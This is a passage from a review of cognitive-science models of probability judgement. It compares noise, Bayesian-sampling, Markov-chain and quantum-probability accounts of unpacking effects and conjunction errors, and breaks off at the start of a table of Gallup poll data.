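The rate of error could reasonably differ between tasks, but the two rows for the search planners are harder to explain. Because (n − 1)d does not depend on how probable the whole is, five segments and five exits should have produced the same excess, but the exits produced twice as much. There were few planners, and different people judged the two sets, so some of that gap may be chance. The study of college majors is a clearer problem, because its four answers for any one course should sum to 1 + 2d, yet the totals were higher for courses that suited all four majors than for courses that suited none. Memory errors can account for this only if people made more of them about statistics than about French literature.

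### Judgements in which the errors cancel

Costello and Watts looked for combinations of judgements in which the errors should cancel. Ordinary probability requires that P(A) + P(B) equals P(A and B) + P(A or B). Each side contains two judgements, so both should contain the same amount of error. In their first analysis, 83 people had judged the probability of Irish weather such as "cloudy", "cold", "cloudy and cold" and "cloudy or cold". Across 12 such pairs, the two sides differed on average by only 0.66 points on a 100-point scale. In 49% of cases, however, people rated the "and" description above one of its two parts, which ordinary probability does not allow.

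A second experiment, with 66 students, added descriptions such as "cold and not windy". Splitting "cold" into "cold and windy" and "cold and not windy" leaves one d uncancelled. Four comparisons of this kind gave average differences between 22.5 and 26.5 points. Two comparisons that left 2d uncancelled gave 48.7 and 52.7, about double. This is good evidence that each additional judgement adds the same amount.

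The cancellation was less exact this time. The difference averaged −3.9 points for the equation above and +3.8 for a similar one. Each average is based on 594 values, so neither deviation is likely to be due to chance. The combined average of −0.01 is close to zero only because the two deviations offset each other.

Costello and Watts argue that people must be following probability theory, because there would be no reason for rules of thumb to produce errors that cancel. This goes a little too far, since the errors would cancel in any process that pulls consistent estimates linearly towards 50%, whether or not memory is the cause. The size of the pull is also awkward for a theory of small mistakes. The second experiment implies that d is about .25, so people would misread one memory in four and, on average, give an impossible event a probability of 25% and a certain event 75%. Costello and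 Watts do say, however, that misreading memories stands in for noise from any source.

### A few imagined cases

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, derive the same straight line without assuming any misreading. They suppose that a person recalls or imagines a small number of cases, N, and that the event happens in S of them. Estimating the probability as S/N often gives extreme values when N is small. For example, someone who remembers only one throw at a coconut shy, which hit the coconut, would conclude that a hit is certain.

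A sensible person allows for the smallness of the sample. In the model, the person starts with a prior belief about how probable events in general are, which favours neither yes nor no, and updates it with the sample by Bayes' rule. The result is the same as adding b imaginary cases in which the event happens and b in which it does not:

estimate = (S + b) / (N + 2b)

With b = 1, one successful throw gives an estimate of 2/3 instead of 1. Since S is Np on average, the average estimate is

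(Np + b) / (N + 2b) = [N / (N + 2b)] × p + b / (N + 2b)

If we write d for b/(N + 2b), then N/(N + 2b) equals 1 − 2d, and the formula again becomes (1 − 2d)p + d. The Bayesian sampler therefore also predicts that the judgements of n separate parts add up to (n − 1)d more than the judgement of the whole, where d now depends on the number of samples. With b = 1, d is .05 for 18 samples and .25 for two.

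Two samples allow only three answers (25%, 50% and 75%), but people give many more. Zhu and colleagues suggest that turning a sample into a number itself adds variation.

In their model, the pull towards 50% improves accuracy, because an estimate from a handful of cases is usually closer to the truth if it is moved towards the middle. However, the estimates for the parts of an event then no longer add up to the estimate for the whole. A Bayesian whose priors were consistent across questions would avoid this problem. With four possible outcomes, for example, a consistent prior adds one imaginary case to each, so that each estimate is (S + 1)/(N + 4) and the four sum to 1 on average. The Bayesian sampler instead adds b cases for and b against in every question, however finely the question divides the possibilities. With b = 1 and two samples, the four estimates sum to 1.50, the options traders'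 total. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge the inconsistency and suggest that one simple prior for every question is more practical, because it is often unclear how a real-world event divides into parts.

The subadditivity comes from people starting every question at 50%, which is close to the equal-shares explanation of the fault-tree results. This explanation needs no new theory of probability, only that people break the ordinary theory by using the same starting point for every question.

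Zhu and colleagues compared the two models using conditional probabilities, such as the chance that a frosty day is also icy. The noise model counts frosty days and days that are both frosty and icy, with errors in each count, and divides the second count by the first. The Bayesian sampler estimates conditional probabilities in the same way as other probabilities. The sampler fitted people's average answers better than the noise model or simple relative frequencies did for 40 of 59 people in one experiment and 52 of 84 in a second. When Zhu and colleagues fitted individual answers instead of averages, the result depended on how many samples they allowed, and with 24 or more the noise model fitted most people in the second experiment better. These results don't settle which model is right, but the explicit effect is the same under either.

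### The same event in more words

In both models, an estimate depends on how often the event occurs in memory or imagination. Redescribing the event does not change this frequency, so both models, like any model that attaches probabilities to events, predict no implicit unpacking effect. Zhu and colleagues state this prediction for the noise model.

A later version of the noise model has a way round the problem. Costello and Watts added it because more than 80% of people commit the conjunction error in some experiments, while equal noise for all descriptions allows at most 50%. In this version, people misread a description that joins two events with "and" or "or" more often, with probability d + e. Zhu and colleagues get the same effect by assuming that people draw fewer samples for such descriptions, because each sample takes longer to check. If "homicide" counts as a simple event and "homicide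 by a stranger or by an acquaintance" as a joined one, subtracting the two averages gives

implicit effect = e(1 − 2p)

With e = .10, the extra noise from listing the parts raises the judgement by 6 points for an event with a probability of .2, leaves it unchanged at .5, and lowers it by 6 points at .8. Dasgupta and colleagues' objection that noise can never push an unpacked judgement below the packed one holds only when people judge the parts separately.

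The sign is right for some of the results. Listing the two kinds of killer raised the improbable "homicide", and naming asthma and the flu lowered the probable "natural cause". But the formula contains only the length of the description and the probability of the event, and the experiments changed other things:

- "By day or by night" is as long as "by a stranger or by an acquaintance" and should have raised the judgement by as much. It had no effect.
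- Naming horses among the pets that Sarah might hate took the average from above 50% to below it. Extra noise can move an average towards 50% but never past it. Naming tarantulas in a question of the same form hardly changed the average.
- Naming nine proteins raised the average mark for a headache, which was already above 50, when extra noise should have lowered it.

Extra noise may well exist and would contribute to the implicit effect, but it cannot be the main cause, because the contents of the list matter more than its length.

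### Samples that start from the listed examples

In Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman's model, the contents of a list can affect a person's judgement even though their underlying probabilities are consistent. The model assumes that people cannot consider every possibility, so they think of them one at a time, with each thought leading to the next. They estimate an event's probability by the share of their thoughts that fall inside it. Statisticians use the same procedure, Markov chain Monte Carlo, for calculations too large to do exactly.

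In an invented example, a photograph contains a table and one hidden object, which is a chair (probability .4), a lamp (.3), a plate (.2) or a canoe (.1). A person judges the probability that the hidden object's name begins with C. The correct answer is .5. The person starts with one object in mind and thinks of one of the other three at random. If the new object is more probable, the person switches to it. If it is less probable, the person switches with a probability equal to the new object's probability divided by the old one's, and otherwise counts the old object again. Over many steps, each object comes up in proportion to its probability.

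A short series depends on where it starts. A person who starts from the chair moves to the lamp with probability .75 if the lamp comes to mind, and to the plate with probability .5 if the plate does. The person therefore often stays with the chair, and the chance that the next thought begins with C is 58%. Every alternative is more probable than the canoe, so a person who starts there always leaves. Only one of the three alternatives begins with C, so the chance is 33%.

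This bias soon disappears with four objects, but it can last for hundreds of steps in photographs with several hidden objects, where the number of combinations is enormous. Dasgupta and colleagues assume that a list such as "a chair, a computer, a curtain or any other object beginning with C" starts a separate series at each named example, while a packed question starts each series at random, with common possibilities more likely. Typical examples should then raise the judgement, and atypical ones, such as a cannon, a cow or a canoe, should lower it. Anchoring on the first example could explain the decrease but not the increase, because a chair alone is less probable than an object beginning with C.

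### Guessing what is in a photograph

The experiments used this guessing game. People learned that a friend's photograph contained a certain object, and judged on a slider from 0 to 100 how likely it was to contain another object beginning with a given letter. The question either was packed or listed two or three examples and a catch-all. The table gives the difference in judgements between the listed and packed questions, divided by its standard error. Values above about 2 or below about −2 are unlikely to be due to chance.

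| Experiment | People | Typical examples | Atypical examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Up to 20 seconds to answer | 59 | +4.5 | −5.0 |
| 2. Same lists with two different known objects | 180 | +0.7 and +0.1 | −3.3 and −4.3 |
| 3. Up to 5 seconds to answer | 62 | +4.8 | −4.8 |
| 4. Remembering three digits while answering | 69 | +4.2 | −7.3 |

In the second experiment, "cabin, crosswalk" was typical when the photograph contained a road and atypical when it contained a sink, and the reverse was true of "cup, coffee maker". Each list lowered the judgement only when it was atypical, so the effect depends on how well the examples fit the evidence, not on the words themselves.

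The decrease is better supported than the increase. Typical examples did not raise judgements in the second experiment, which was the largest. Sloman and his co-authors had found an increase only for guns sold at a hardware store, where the example, a staple gun, probably widened what people counted as a gun. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that the increase fades sooner than the decrease as people think longer, and that their time limit allowed them to detect it. But their second experiment used the same 20-second limit as the first and found no increase.

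If the bias comes from stopping sampling too early, haste and distraction should strengthen it in both directions. In the third experiment, faster answers came with a larger increase in judged probability after typical examples, but no larger decrease after atypical ones. Remembering digits enlarged only the decrease. The model fitted best with 230 samples in the first experiment, 170 in the third and 110 in the fourth, which is the expected order. However, the researchers also had to reduce the assumed number of hidden objects from six to three and then two, so the fall in samples does not cleanly measure the effect of haste and distraction.

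Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2017), in *Amortized Hypothesis Generation*, found the same two effects among 84 people. They then asked a second question without examples, such as whether the photograph contained an object beginning with C or R. People who had seen atypical examples in the first question gave lower answers to the second too, but typical examples had no such after-effect. A further experiment, with 80 people, suggested that people reuse their earlier answer rather than the individual possibilities they had thought of. This would explain why studying a list of words did not affect the students' later judgements of whether Sarah hates some types of pets, since they had no earlier answer to reuse.

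### Combining the two mechanisms

Zhu and colleagues propose that the explicit and implicit effects have different causes. They attribute the explicit effect to hedging on small samples, or to noise, which makes separately judged parts add up to too much. They attribute the implicit effect to the starting point of the samples, which moves a single judgement up or down. *The Bayesian Sampler* treats each sample as independent of the last, so it lacks the second mechanism. The same group's revised model, *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, makes successive samples depend on each other, and also covers choices, confidence and response times.

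This combination is the strongest argument for keeping ordinary probability. A person's beliefs can satisfy all of Kolmogorov's rules, and the wording matters because it determines which of those beliefs the person consults before answering. The combination also predicts that the implicit unpacking effect should disappear when people have enough time to think, which a theory that assigns probabilities to descriptions need not predict.

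Some unpacking effects do not seem to involve sampling. Zhu and colleagues accept that people probably reason directly about coins and dice instead of sampling. The same should hold for the 100 lottery tickets, yet the choice of examples still changed people's answers. People also should not have needed samples to judge the risk of a headache, since they had just read what the risk was.

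## The quantum account: interference between questions

In the quantum account, unlike in the sampling models, considering one question changes a person's beliefs before they consider the next. Someone who thinks about strangers and then about homicide can therefore reach a different probability from someone who thinks about homicide straight away.

Measuring one property of a particle can change the result of measuring another, so physicists in the 1920s needed a theory of probability that allowed for this. Busemeyer, Pothos and colleagues (2011), in *A Quantum Theoretical Explanation for Probability Judgment Errors*, apply that theory to human judgement. They borrow only the mathematics and do not claim that the brain is a quantum computer. Bordley had pointed out in 1998 that quantum theory could explain unpacking effects, and Riccardo Franco, one of Busemeyer's co-authors, had already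 treated judgements of combined events as a sequence of questions.

### Beliefs as an arrow

A person's state of belief can be drawn as an arrow of length 1 on a sheet of paper. Physicists call this arrow the state vector. The answers "yes" and "no" to a question are two lines at right angles, both passing through the arrow's starting point. The arrow's projection onto the "yes" line runs from the starting point to the foot of a perpendicular dropped from the arrow's tip. By the Born rule, named after the physicist Max Born, the squared length of this projection is the probability of "yes". The probability of "no" comes from the other line in the same way, and the two sum to 1 by Pythagoras' theorem because the arrow has length 1.

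Once the person concludes "yes", the arrow moves onto the "yes" line and returns to length 1, so the answer is certain to be "yes" if the same question comes up again.

Modelling realistic beliefs takes more than two dimensions. Busemeyer and colleagues use a well-known puzzle about Linda, a former philosophy student and anti-nuclear campaigner. Suppose that asking whether Linda is a feminist also brings to mind whether she is young or old, and gay or straight. The three features have eight combinations, and each is a direction at right angles to the other seven. "Linda is a feminist" covers four of these directions, which form a subspace in the way that two directions form a plane. Its probability is the squared length of the arrow's projection onto that subspace. A space with lengths and angles of this kind is called a Hilbert space.

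So far this is ordinary probability in another notation. The squared lengths of the shadows on the eight directions are eight probabilities that sum to 1. The probability of an event made up of several perpendicular directions is exactly the sum of their probabilities, so there can be no unpacking effect.

The difference comes from incompatible questions, which need different sets of axes, whereas compatible questions can share one set. When someone is certain about one question, their arrow lies along one of its axes. If another question's axes are at a slant to that arrow, the person must be uncertain about that question. People therefore have to take incompatible questions one at a time, and the order can matter. *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'*, an earlier draft of the 2011 article, gives the example of an undecided voter. The probability of answering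 "yes" to "Democrat" and then "yes" to "moderate" is .24. In the opposite order it is 0, because the voter's arrow starts at right angles to "moderate".

Busemeyer and colleagues suggest that people treat questions as incompatible to save effort. Suppose that Linda could have one of four professions at one of two salary levels, which gives eight combinations. Representing every pairing of these with the eight combinations about feminism would take 64 dimensions. Someone who has rarely thought about feminism and bank jobs together can use the same eight dimensions for both subjects and switch between two sets of axes.

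Order does affect judgements. In a study that Busemeyer and colleagues cite, 315 physicians at first put the chance that a woman had an infection at 67%. Those who then saw her history and physical examination before her laboratory tests ended at 51%, and those who saw the same evidence in reverse order ended at 59%. The classical theory does not explain the difference, unless the order is itself informative. An older explanation is that people give more weight to whatever they learned last.

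### Two routes to the same answer

Let A now be the packed event, "homicide", and let B be the detail that the killer was a stranger. In the model, someone who judges "homicide" projects the arrow straight onto A. Someone who judges "homicide by a stranger or by an acquaintance" takes two routes, one through B to A and one through not-B to A, and adds their probabilities. The two answers are related by

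P(A) = P(B, then A) + P(not-B, then A) + interference

The left-hand side is the packed judgement, and the first two terms on the right add up to the unpacked one. Ordinary probability has the same equation without the last term, which is the interference. The implicit effect is therefore the interference with its sign reversed.

A two-dimensional example shows where the interference comes from. B is the horizontal axis, not-B is the vertical axis, and the arrow points at 45 degrees between them. The line for A is either 10 degrees above the B axis or 10 degrees below it.

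| Position of A | Packed | Through B | Through not-B | Unpacked | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 degrees below the B axis | .33 | .485 | .015 | .50 | −.17 |
| 10 degrees above the B axis | .67 | .485 | .015 | .50 | +.17 |

The arrow's shadow on B has length .707, and that shadow's own shadow on A has length .696. The same two steps through not-B give a length of .123. When A lies above the B axis, the two final shadows point the same way along A, so the arrow's direct shadow on A is .696 + .123 = .819, and its square is .67. When A lies below the axis, they point in opposite directions, so the direct shadow is .574, and its square is .33. The unpacked judgement squares the two lengths before adding them, which gives .50 in both cases. Interference is the difference between the direct and unpacked results, and it arises because the direct judgement combines the lengths before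 squaring.

The draft's voter example shows the same thing in three dimensions. The voter answers "yes" to "conservative" with probability .67 if that question comes first, and .50 after deciding whether he or she is an independent.

### Strangers and pneumonia

Busemeyer and colleagues apply interference to both kinds of implicit effect. They treat a stranger as the likely kind of killer and an acquaintance as the unlikely kind. Listing both raised the judged probability of homicide, so the interference must be negative, and the indirect routes lead to "homicide" more easily than the direct one. Naming pneumonia lowered the judged probability of death from disease, so the interference must be positive. A person who starts from pneumonia finds it harder to reach the conclusion than if they had gone to it directly. This matches Sloman and colleagues' explanation of atypical examples.

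Unlike support theory, the quantum formula covers unpacking effects of both signs. It also covers conjunction errors, which support theory was not mainly designed to explain. In a 1984 study by Morier and Borgida, people gave "Linda is a bank teller" an average probability of .26 and "Linda is a feminist and a bank teller" .36. In the model, people judge the combined description by the route through "feminist". The direct judgement of "bank teller" is the sum of that route, the route through "not a feminist" and the interference, so it falls below .36 when the interference is negative enough to outweigh the route through "not a feminist". The main attraction of the account is that it explains conjunction errors and unpacking effects with one term.

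The quantum account is difficult to apply to unpacking, however. If a stranger killed someone, the death was a homicide, so a representation that respected this would put the subspace for "killed by a stranger" inside the subspace for "homicide". The two questions would then be compatible, and the interference would be zero. The same goes for pneumonia and disease. The account can explain unpacking effects only if people represent the part as not fully contained in the whole.

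The draft accepts this for a similar error, in which people think an Alpine photograph more likely to come from Switzerland than from Europe. But for homicide, it assumes that a person who has settled on either kind of killer is certain of "homicide", so the unpacked judgement becomes P(B) + P(not-B), which is always 1. Everyone who read the list should then have been certain that the death was a homicide, but the median answer was .25. The 2011 article avoids this mistake by not fixing the probability of homicide given each kind of killer, but it therefore allows a person to be less than certain that a killing by a stranger is a homicide.

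### The order of the questions

Nobody asks the participants whether the killer was a stranger. They read one description and give one number, and the model supposes that they consider B before A. The whole effect depends on this. Someone who considers A first and then B or not-B gets

P(A) × P(B given A) + P(A) × P(not-B given A) = P(A)

which is the packed judgement. In "homicide by a stranger or by an acquaintance", the word "homicide" even comes first.

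Busemeyer and colleagues' general rule is that people consider a cause before its effect, and otherwise consider the more likely event first. In the plane example, B and not-B each have a probability of .50. When A has a probability of .33, B and not-B come first, and the unpacked judgement is .50 as before. When A has a probability of .67, A comes first, and the unpacked judgement is .67, so the unpacking effect disappears.

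In a plane, this holds whatever the numbers, because the probability of moving from one line to another is the same in both directions. Starting from the more probable answer therefore never lowers the probability of any part, so the unpacked judgement can't fall below the packed one. In three or more dimensions a decrease is still possible under this rule, but the article doesn't use the rule in its treatment of unpacking and instead puts B first in every case.

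A defender could plausibly say that the list makes the reader consider B first, by bringing strangers to mind. But studying a word list beforehand hardly changed the students' judgements about Sarah's pets. If reading "horses" inside a description counts as considering a question, it is not obvious why reading it a minute earlier does not. The model would need a separate account of when a person has considered something thoroughly enough to move the arrow.

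The quantum account has some evidence that order matters in a related task. In an experiment by Stolarz-Fantino and colleagues, which the 2011 article reports, 102 people judged a combined event before its unlikely component. On average, they gave the combined event a probability of .26 and the component .18. Another 105 people judged the component first, and the averages were .17 for the combined event and .14 for the component, a difference that could be chance. The model predicts the smaller gap, because people who have just judged the unlikely event tend to start from it. An equivalent test for unpacking would be to ask people how likely it is that the killer was a stranger, and then ask them for the probability of plain "homicide". Their answers should move towards those of people who read the list.

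Miyadera and Phillips (2012), in *A Quantum Probability-theoretic account of human judgment using Positive-Operator-Valued Measures*, offer a way to avoid choosing an order. They replace projections with generalised measurements, which are blurred versions of projections and can sometimes return "yes" even when the arrow lies along "no". They then set conditions that any rule for "A and B" should satisfy. For instance, the probabilities of all the combinations of answers should sum to 1, and "Linda is a feminist and Linda is a feminist" should mean the same as "Linda is a feminist".

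One rule that satisfies these conditions mixes the two orders. For questions without blur, it averages the A-first and B-first probabilities with weights p and 1 − p. With p at one half, the unpacked judgement in the plane example becomes .41 when the packed one is .33, and .59 when the packed one is .67. The effect is half as large as before and has the same sign, as it would if half of the participants considered A first. This seems more believable than assuming that all of them did, but it adds a parameter, p, that has to be estimated.

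Miyadera and Phillips also prove that the effect doesn't depend on their particular rule. If two questions are incompatible, then however one defines "and", there is some state of belief for which the probabilities of "A and B" and "A and not B" don't sum to the probability of A, or the corresponding sum fails for B. The theorem does not identify these states or show whether the sum will be too high or too low.

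The theorem is strictly about the total effect, because it compares one probability with a sum of two. Both quantum models treat the judgement of a list as that sum. If people judge the parts separately by the same routes, the models therefore predict an explicit effect of zero, although experiments find the explicit effect more reliably than the implicit one. For "homicide by day or by night", the implicit effect was zero and the explicit effect was 11 points, the reverse of what one would expect from the models.

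The rule that the more likely event is considered first can make probabilities sum to more than 1. Miyadera and Phillips show this with two yes-or-no questions whose axes are 45 degrees apart. If "yes" has a probability of .93 for one question and .75 for the other, the rule gives the four combinations of answers probabilities of .47, .47, .375 and .125, which sum to 1.43. They count this against Busemeyer's model, since their own conditions rule it out. It might be a strength in a description of people, because people's totals do exceed 1. But the rule does not explain the Tel Aviv physicians' judgements. How long a patient will live is a single question with four perpendicular answers, so under the model their probabilities should sum to exactly 1, and the physicians' summed to 1.64.

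### What fixes the angles

To match an observed implicit effect, a modeller chooses the interference that produces it. The interference is −.05 for homicide by a stranger or an acquaintance, 0 for homicide by day or night, and about +.12 for the horses among Sarah's pets. Quantum theory limits the size of the interference to twice the square root of the product of the two route probabilities, but this limit is loose. If the list has a probability of .25, made up of routes of .15 and .10, the interference can lie anywhere between −.245 and +.245, so the packed judgement can be anything from about .005 to .495.

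In the plane model, the sign of the interference can't be predicted from how likely or typical the named example is. If A is 10 degrees above the B axis and the arrow is at 20 degrees, B has a probability of .88 and the interference is +.11. If the arrow is at 70 degrees instead, the probability of B falls to .12, but the interference is still +.11. The sign depends on whether A and the arrow are on the same side of the B axis, which can't be determined from the probability of B.

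In larger spaces, Busemeyer and colleagues connect the sign of the interference to the features that the two routes bring to mind. If the features that fit a killing by a stranger tend to conflict with those that fit a killing by an acquaintance, the interference is negative. But they first inferred the sign from the data and then interpreted it this way, and it isn't clear why pneumonia and the other diseases should share features while strangers and acquaintances conflict. The draft suggests using a scaling method to estimate the angles from judgements. This would make the account testable if the angles were estimated from one set of judgements and used to predict another.

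There is more evidence about when interference should be absent. The draft's working hypothesis is that experience with a combination of events makes the questions compatible. It cites findings that conjunction errors disappear after training on pairs of events, and that the effect of order on some inferences shrinks with training. It also suggests that a table of joint frequencies would help make the questions compatible. For unpacking, this implies that people who deal with an event and its parts every day should show little implicit effect. The one relevant result is weak evidence against this. Hill's more experienced search planners were no less likely than the others to raise the probability of an event they had just divided into parts.

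Order effects offer another check that does not use unpacking data. Compatible questions give the same probabilities in either order, so if people's answers to "homicide?" and "stranger?" do not depend on which comes first, a modeller should not invoke interference between them. Order effects are well known in opinion polls, where researchers have tested quantum models in more detail.

### Quantum and classical models fitted to the same answers

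The 2011 article compares models of order effects using data from a study by Trueblood and Busemeyer. The 291 students read short accounts of robberies, larcenies and burglaries, and judged the probability of guilt before any evidence, after one side's case and after the other's. The average final judgement was .69 when a weak defence followed a strong prosecution, and .78 when the order was reversed. Across the twelve averages compared, the fitted quantum model was off by about 1 point and a model that averages the evidence step by step was off by about 7. The quantum model did well, but the averaging model is a rule of thumb, so we can learn little about ordinary probability from the comparison.

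Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap Between Subjective Probability and Probability Judgments*, tested the quantum account against a stronger rival, the Bayesian sampler of Zhu and colleagues, which assumes that people adjust estimates from small samples towards 50%. Just before the 2020 presidential election, 1,162 Americans each made 78 probability judgements about Biden or Trump winning in three states. The questions covered single results, pairs of results joined by "and" or "or", and one result given another.

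The quantum sequential sampler has two parts. The first is a set of underlying probabilities with one interference parameter. When that parameter is zero, the probabilities are classical. The second part turns a probability into an estimate, which starts from a spread of values centred on 50 and moves up or down a scale from 0 to 100 in small steps. The underlying probability affects how often the estimate steps up, and a bias parameter can favour upward steps equally for all questions.

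Huang and colleagues fitted the models to each person separately. The first column of figures below is the Bayesian information criterion, which measures how badly a model fits and adds a penalty for each adjustable parameter. The other two columns show how badly the models predicted answers to the "and" questions or the "or" questions when fitted without them. Lower figures are better in all three columns.

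| Model | Average criterion | Error on unseen "and" questions | Error on unseen "or" questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum sequential sampler | 616.5 | 183.8 | 209.6 |
| The same without interference | 618.3 | 185.8 | 217.0 |
| Bayesian sampler | 662.9 | 231.2 | 204.7 |
| Random answers | 718.4 | – | – |

The quantum sequential sampler beats the Bayesian sampler by 46 points, but interference accounts for fewer than 2 of them. The rest comes from the model's other ingredients, which a model based on ordinary probability could use unchanged. The Bayesian sampler did best at predicting answers to "or" questions.

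Much of the gain probably comes from the upward bias. The judged probabilities of an event and its opposite summed to about 1.2, with 72% of pairs above 1. Support theory, the Bayesian sampler and projection in Hilbert space all imply a sum of exactly 1. Huang and colleagues suggest that the election may explain the excess, since a Trump supporter who expects Biden to win Michigan may still be reluctant to give Trump a low probability.

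Interference matters more for some people than the averages suggest. Adding it to the model improved the fit significantly for 576 of the 1,162 participants, compared with about 58 expected by chance, and for 95 under a much stricter threshold. The model without interference was visibly worse at predicting the average answers of those 95. This is evidence that classical probability with noise, or at least with the kind of noise in this model, does not fully explain the judgements of a minority of participants.

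The data also contradict the 2011 quantum model when it is used alone. In that model, a combined event can seem more probable than its less likely component but never more probable than both, because the combined event's probability is that of the more likely component multiplied by a number no greater than 1. In the election study, people rated the combined event above both components in 37% of cases. Huang and colleagues had to add the sampling process to account for such answers.

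They also found that people gave nearly the same answers to "A and B" as to "B and A". This agrees with ordinary probability and with the rule that people consider the more likely event first, whatever the wording. It makes it harder to argue that the wording of a list leads everyone to consider B first.

On Zhu and colleagues' earlier weather judgements, the two models scored almost the same, 1,607 for the Bayesian sampler and 1,610 for the quantum sequential sampler. One reason Huang and colleagues give is that people know which kinds of weather tend to occur together and so treat the questions as compatible. This explanation follows from the hypothesis about experience, but they also point to other differences, such as answers being typed as numbers instead of given on a slider.

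They see quantum reasoning as a less demanding substitute for classical reasoning, in which people reason classically within groups of familiar questions and switch axes between groups. They add that quantum probability, like classical probability, meets the conditions that protect a person from accepting bets that lose whatever happens. But someone who prices two descriptions of the same event differently is not protected. In the plane example with A below the axis, a person might sell a $100 bet on "homicide" for $33 and buy the same bet, described as "homicide by a stranger or by an acquaintance", for $50. The payouts cancel, so the person loses $17 whatever happens.

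Huang and Busemeyer have since compared the quantum sequential sampler with the Bayesian sampler and the noise model of Costello and Watts, using further combinations of judgements for which probability theory prescribes a fixed value. The quantum model did best, including on how errors decline among people who score higher on a test of reflective thinking, but Huang and Busemeyer also report limitations of the model. These comparisons do not settle the question of unpacking, because the election study contained no packed and unpacked descriptions of the same event. Huang and colleagues also left out *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, the classical alternative that predicts an implicit unpacking effect, because it could not yet be fitted directly to data.

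## A measurement model without the Born rule

In the quantum account, only the Born rule turns a state and a question into a probability. The general tension-reduction (GTR) model replaces the rule with a mechanism that can work in many ways, one of which gives the same probabilities as the Born rule. Diederik Aerts proposed an early form of the mechanism in the 1980s to explain chance in quantum physics. He and Massimiliano Sassoli de Bianchi later applied the general version to opinion polls.

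### A particle, a sphere and an elastic band

Aerts, Beltran and colleagues (2016), in *Quantum Cognition Beyond Hilbert Space I*, set out the mechanism for a yes-or-no question. The state is a point on the surface of a sphere of radius 1, and an abstract particle sits at that point. "Yes" and "no" are two opposite points on the sphere, with an elastic band stretched between them. The answer then comes about in three steps:

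1. The particle drops onto the band, at right angles to it, and sticks.
2. The band breaks at a random point.
3. The two pieces shrink towards their own ends, and the piece with the particle on it pulls the particle to "yes" or "no".

Positions on the band run from −1 at "no" to 1 at "yes". If θ is the angle between the state and the "yes" point, measured at the centre of the sphere, the particle lands at cos θ. It goes to "yes" if the band breaks anywhere between the "no" end and the particle. Let ρ(x) be the breaking density, which says how likely the band is to break near each position x. Then

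p(yes) = ∫ ρ(x) dx, taken from −1 to cos θ

If the band is equally likely to break at every point, ρ(x) is ½ everywhere and

p(yes) = ½(1 + cos θ)

This is the Born rule for two answers. Angles on the sphere are twice as large as angles in the arrow picture, so an arrow 30 degrees from the "yes" line becomes a point 60 degrees from "yes". Both pictures give a probability of .75 for "yes".

The simplest uneven band can break only within a distance ε of some centre d, and is equally likely to break at any point there. If the particle lands on this stretch,

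p(yes) = ½(1 + (cos θ − d)/ε)

If it lands nearer to "yes" than the whole stretch, the answer is certainly "yes", and if it lands nearer to "no", the answer is certainly "no". The Born rule is the case in which ε is 1 and d is 0. For a state 60 degrees from "yes", which lands at .5, different bands give very different answers:

| Where the band can break | ε | d | p(yes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere | 1 | 0 | .75 |
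| From 0 to 1 | .5 | .5 | .50 |
| From −.4 to .4 | .4 | 0 | 1 |

For three answers, the band becomes a triangular membrane with an answer at each corner. Lines from the particle to the corners divide the membrane into three smaller triangles. The membrane starts to disintegrate at a random point, and the particle goes to the corner opposite the small triangle that contains this point. If all points are equally likely, an answer's probability is the opposite triangle's share of the membrane's area, which is again the Born rule. Four answers need a tetrahedron, and more answers need higher-dimensional shapes. The extended Bloch representation is the version of the model that keeps Hilbert space states. The general model also allows other sets of states.

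In Busemeyer's account, the state is a person's state of belief, but for Aerts and his colleagues it belongs to the concept that the question is about, such as honesty, and is the same for everyone who reads the question. The band belongs to the person answering, so two people can have different probabilities of saying "yes" to the same question in the same state, which the Born rule does not allow.

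### The Born rule as an average

If people have different bands, it is puzzling that the Born rule fits so many experiments. Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi (2014), in *The unreasonable success of quantum probability II*, answer that the rule is the average over all possible ways of breaking. A large and varied group would then follow the rule even if none of its members did.

To define an average over all possible bands, they divided the band into n cells of equal length and let each cell be either breakable or not. With two cells, there are three possible bands, because at least one cell must be breakable. The left half contains the breaking point with probability 1 if only that half can break, 0 if only the right half can, and ½ if both can. The average is ½, the same probability as for a uniform band. The average also matches the uniform band for any other number of cells.

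The philosopher Nicholas Shackel objected that the result depends on the choice of cells, and that letting n grow adds nothing, since the average is uniform from the start. Sassoli de Bianchi (2026), in *Are quantum measurements universal?*, replies that the cells were only one way to express a more general condition. Suppose someone cuts a band into pieces of equal length and glues them together in a different order. If the original and rearranged bands are always equally likely to be chosen, the average is uniform, however the choice is made.

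This condition requires a notion of length. Sassoli de Bianchi proves that no density stays the same if the pieces may also be stretched and squeezed, so the uniform average does not follow from ignorance alone. Other ways of choosing a band at random give different results. If ε and d are drawn at random, with all allowed pairs equally likely, the resulting segment covers the middle of the band more often than its ends. A state 60 degrees from "yes" then gets an average probability of about .83 instead of .75.

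Applied to psychology, the argument therefore assumes that people's bands, taken together, favour no part of the scale from "no" to "yes". Nobody has measured this. Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi admit that finding one person's band would mean asking them the same question many times from different starting states, and somehow keeping them from remembering their earlier answers.

The average also covers only one question at a time. *Beyond-Quantum Modeling of Question Order Effects and Response Replicability in Psychological Measurements* (Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi, 2015) gives an example with two respondents who each answer two questions. One respondent's band can break anywhere, and the other's can break only within .4 of the centre. Each uses the same symmetrical band for both questions. Yet the average of their answers to the pair of questions fits the model only with two different bands,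 both slightly off centre, because the average of a product is not generally the product of the averages. So even if the Born rule holds for a group's answers to a single question, it may fail when the group answers several in a row.

### Two polls

Aerts had long used Hilbert space to model concepts and decisions. In *On the Foundations of the Brussels Operational-Realistic Approach to Cognition*, Aerts, Sassoli de Bianchi and Sozzo (2018) name two findings that led them beyond it. One is the question order effect, in which people's answers to two questions depend on which comes first. The other is response replicability, in which people who are asked a question again repeat their answer, even if they have answered another question in between.

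Their data on order effects come from 1997 Gallup polls. In one, about a thousand people said whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy and whether Al Gore was. Half of them answered the Clinton question first. In the other, people said whether two banned baseball players, Pete Rose and Shoeless Joe Jackson, should be eligible for the Hall of Fame. The table gives the shares of people who gave each pair of answers, leaving out those who did not say yes or no.

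| Answers | Clinton first | Gore first | Rose first | Jackson first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
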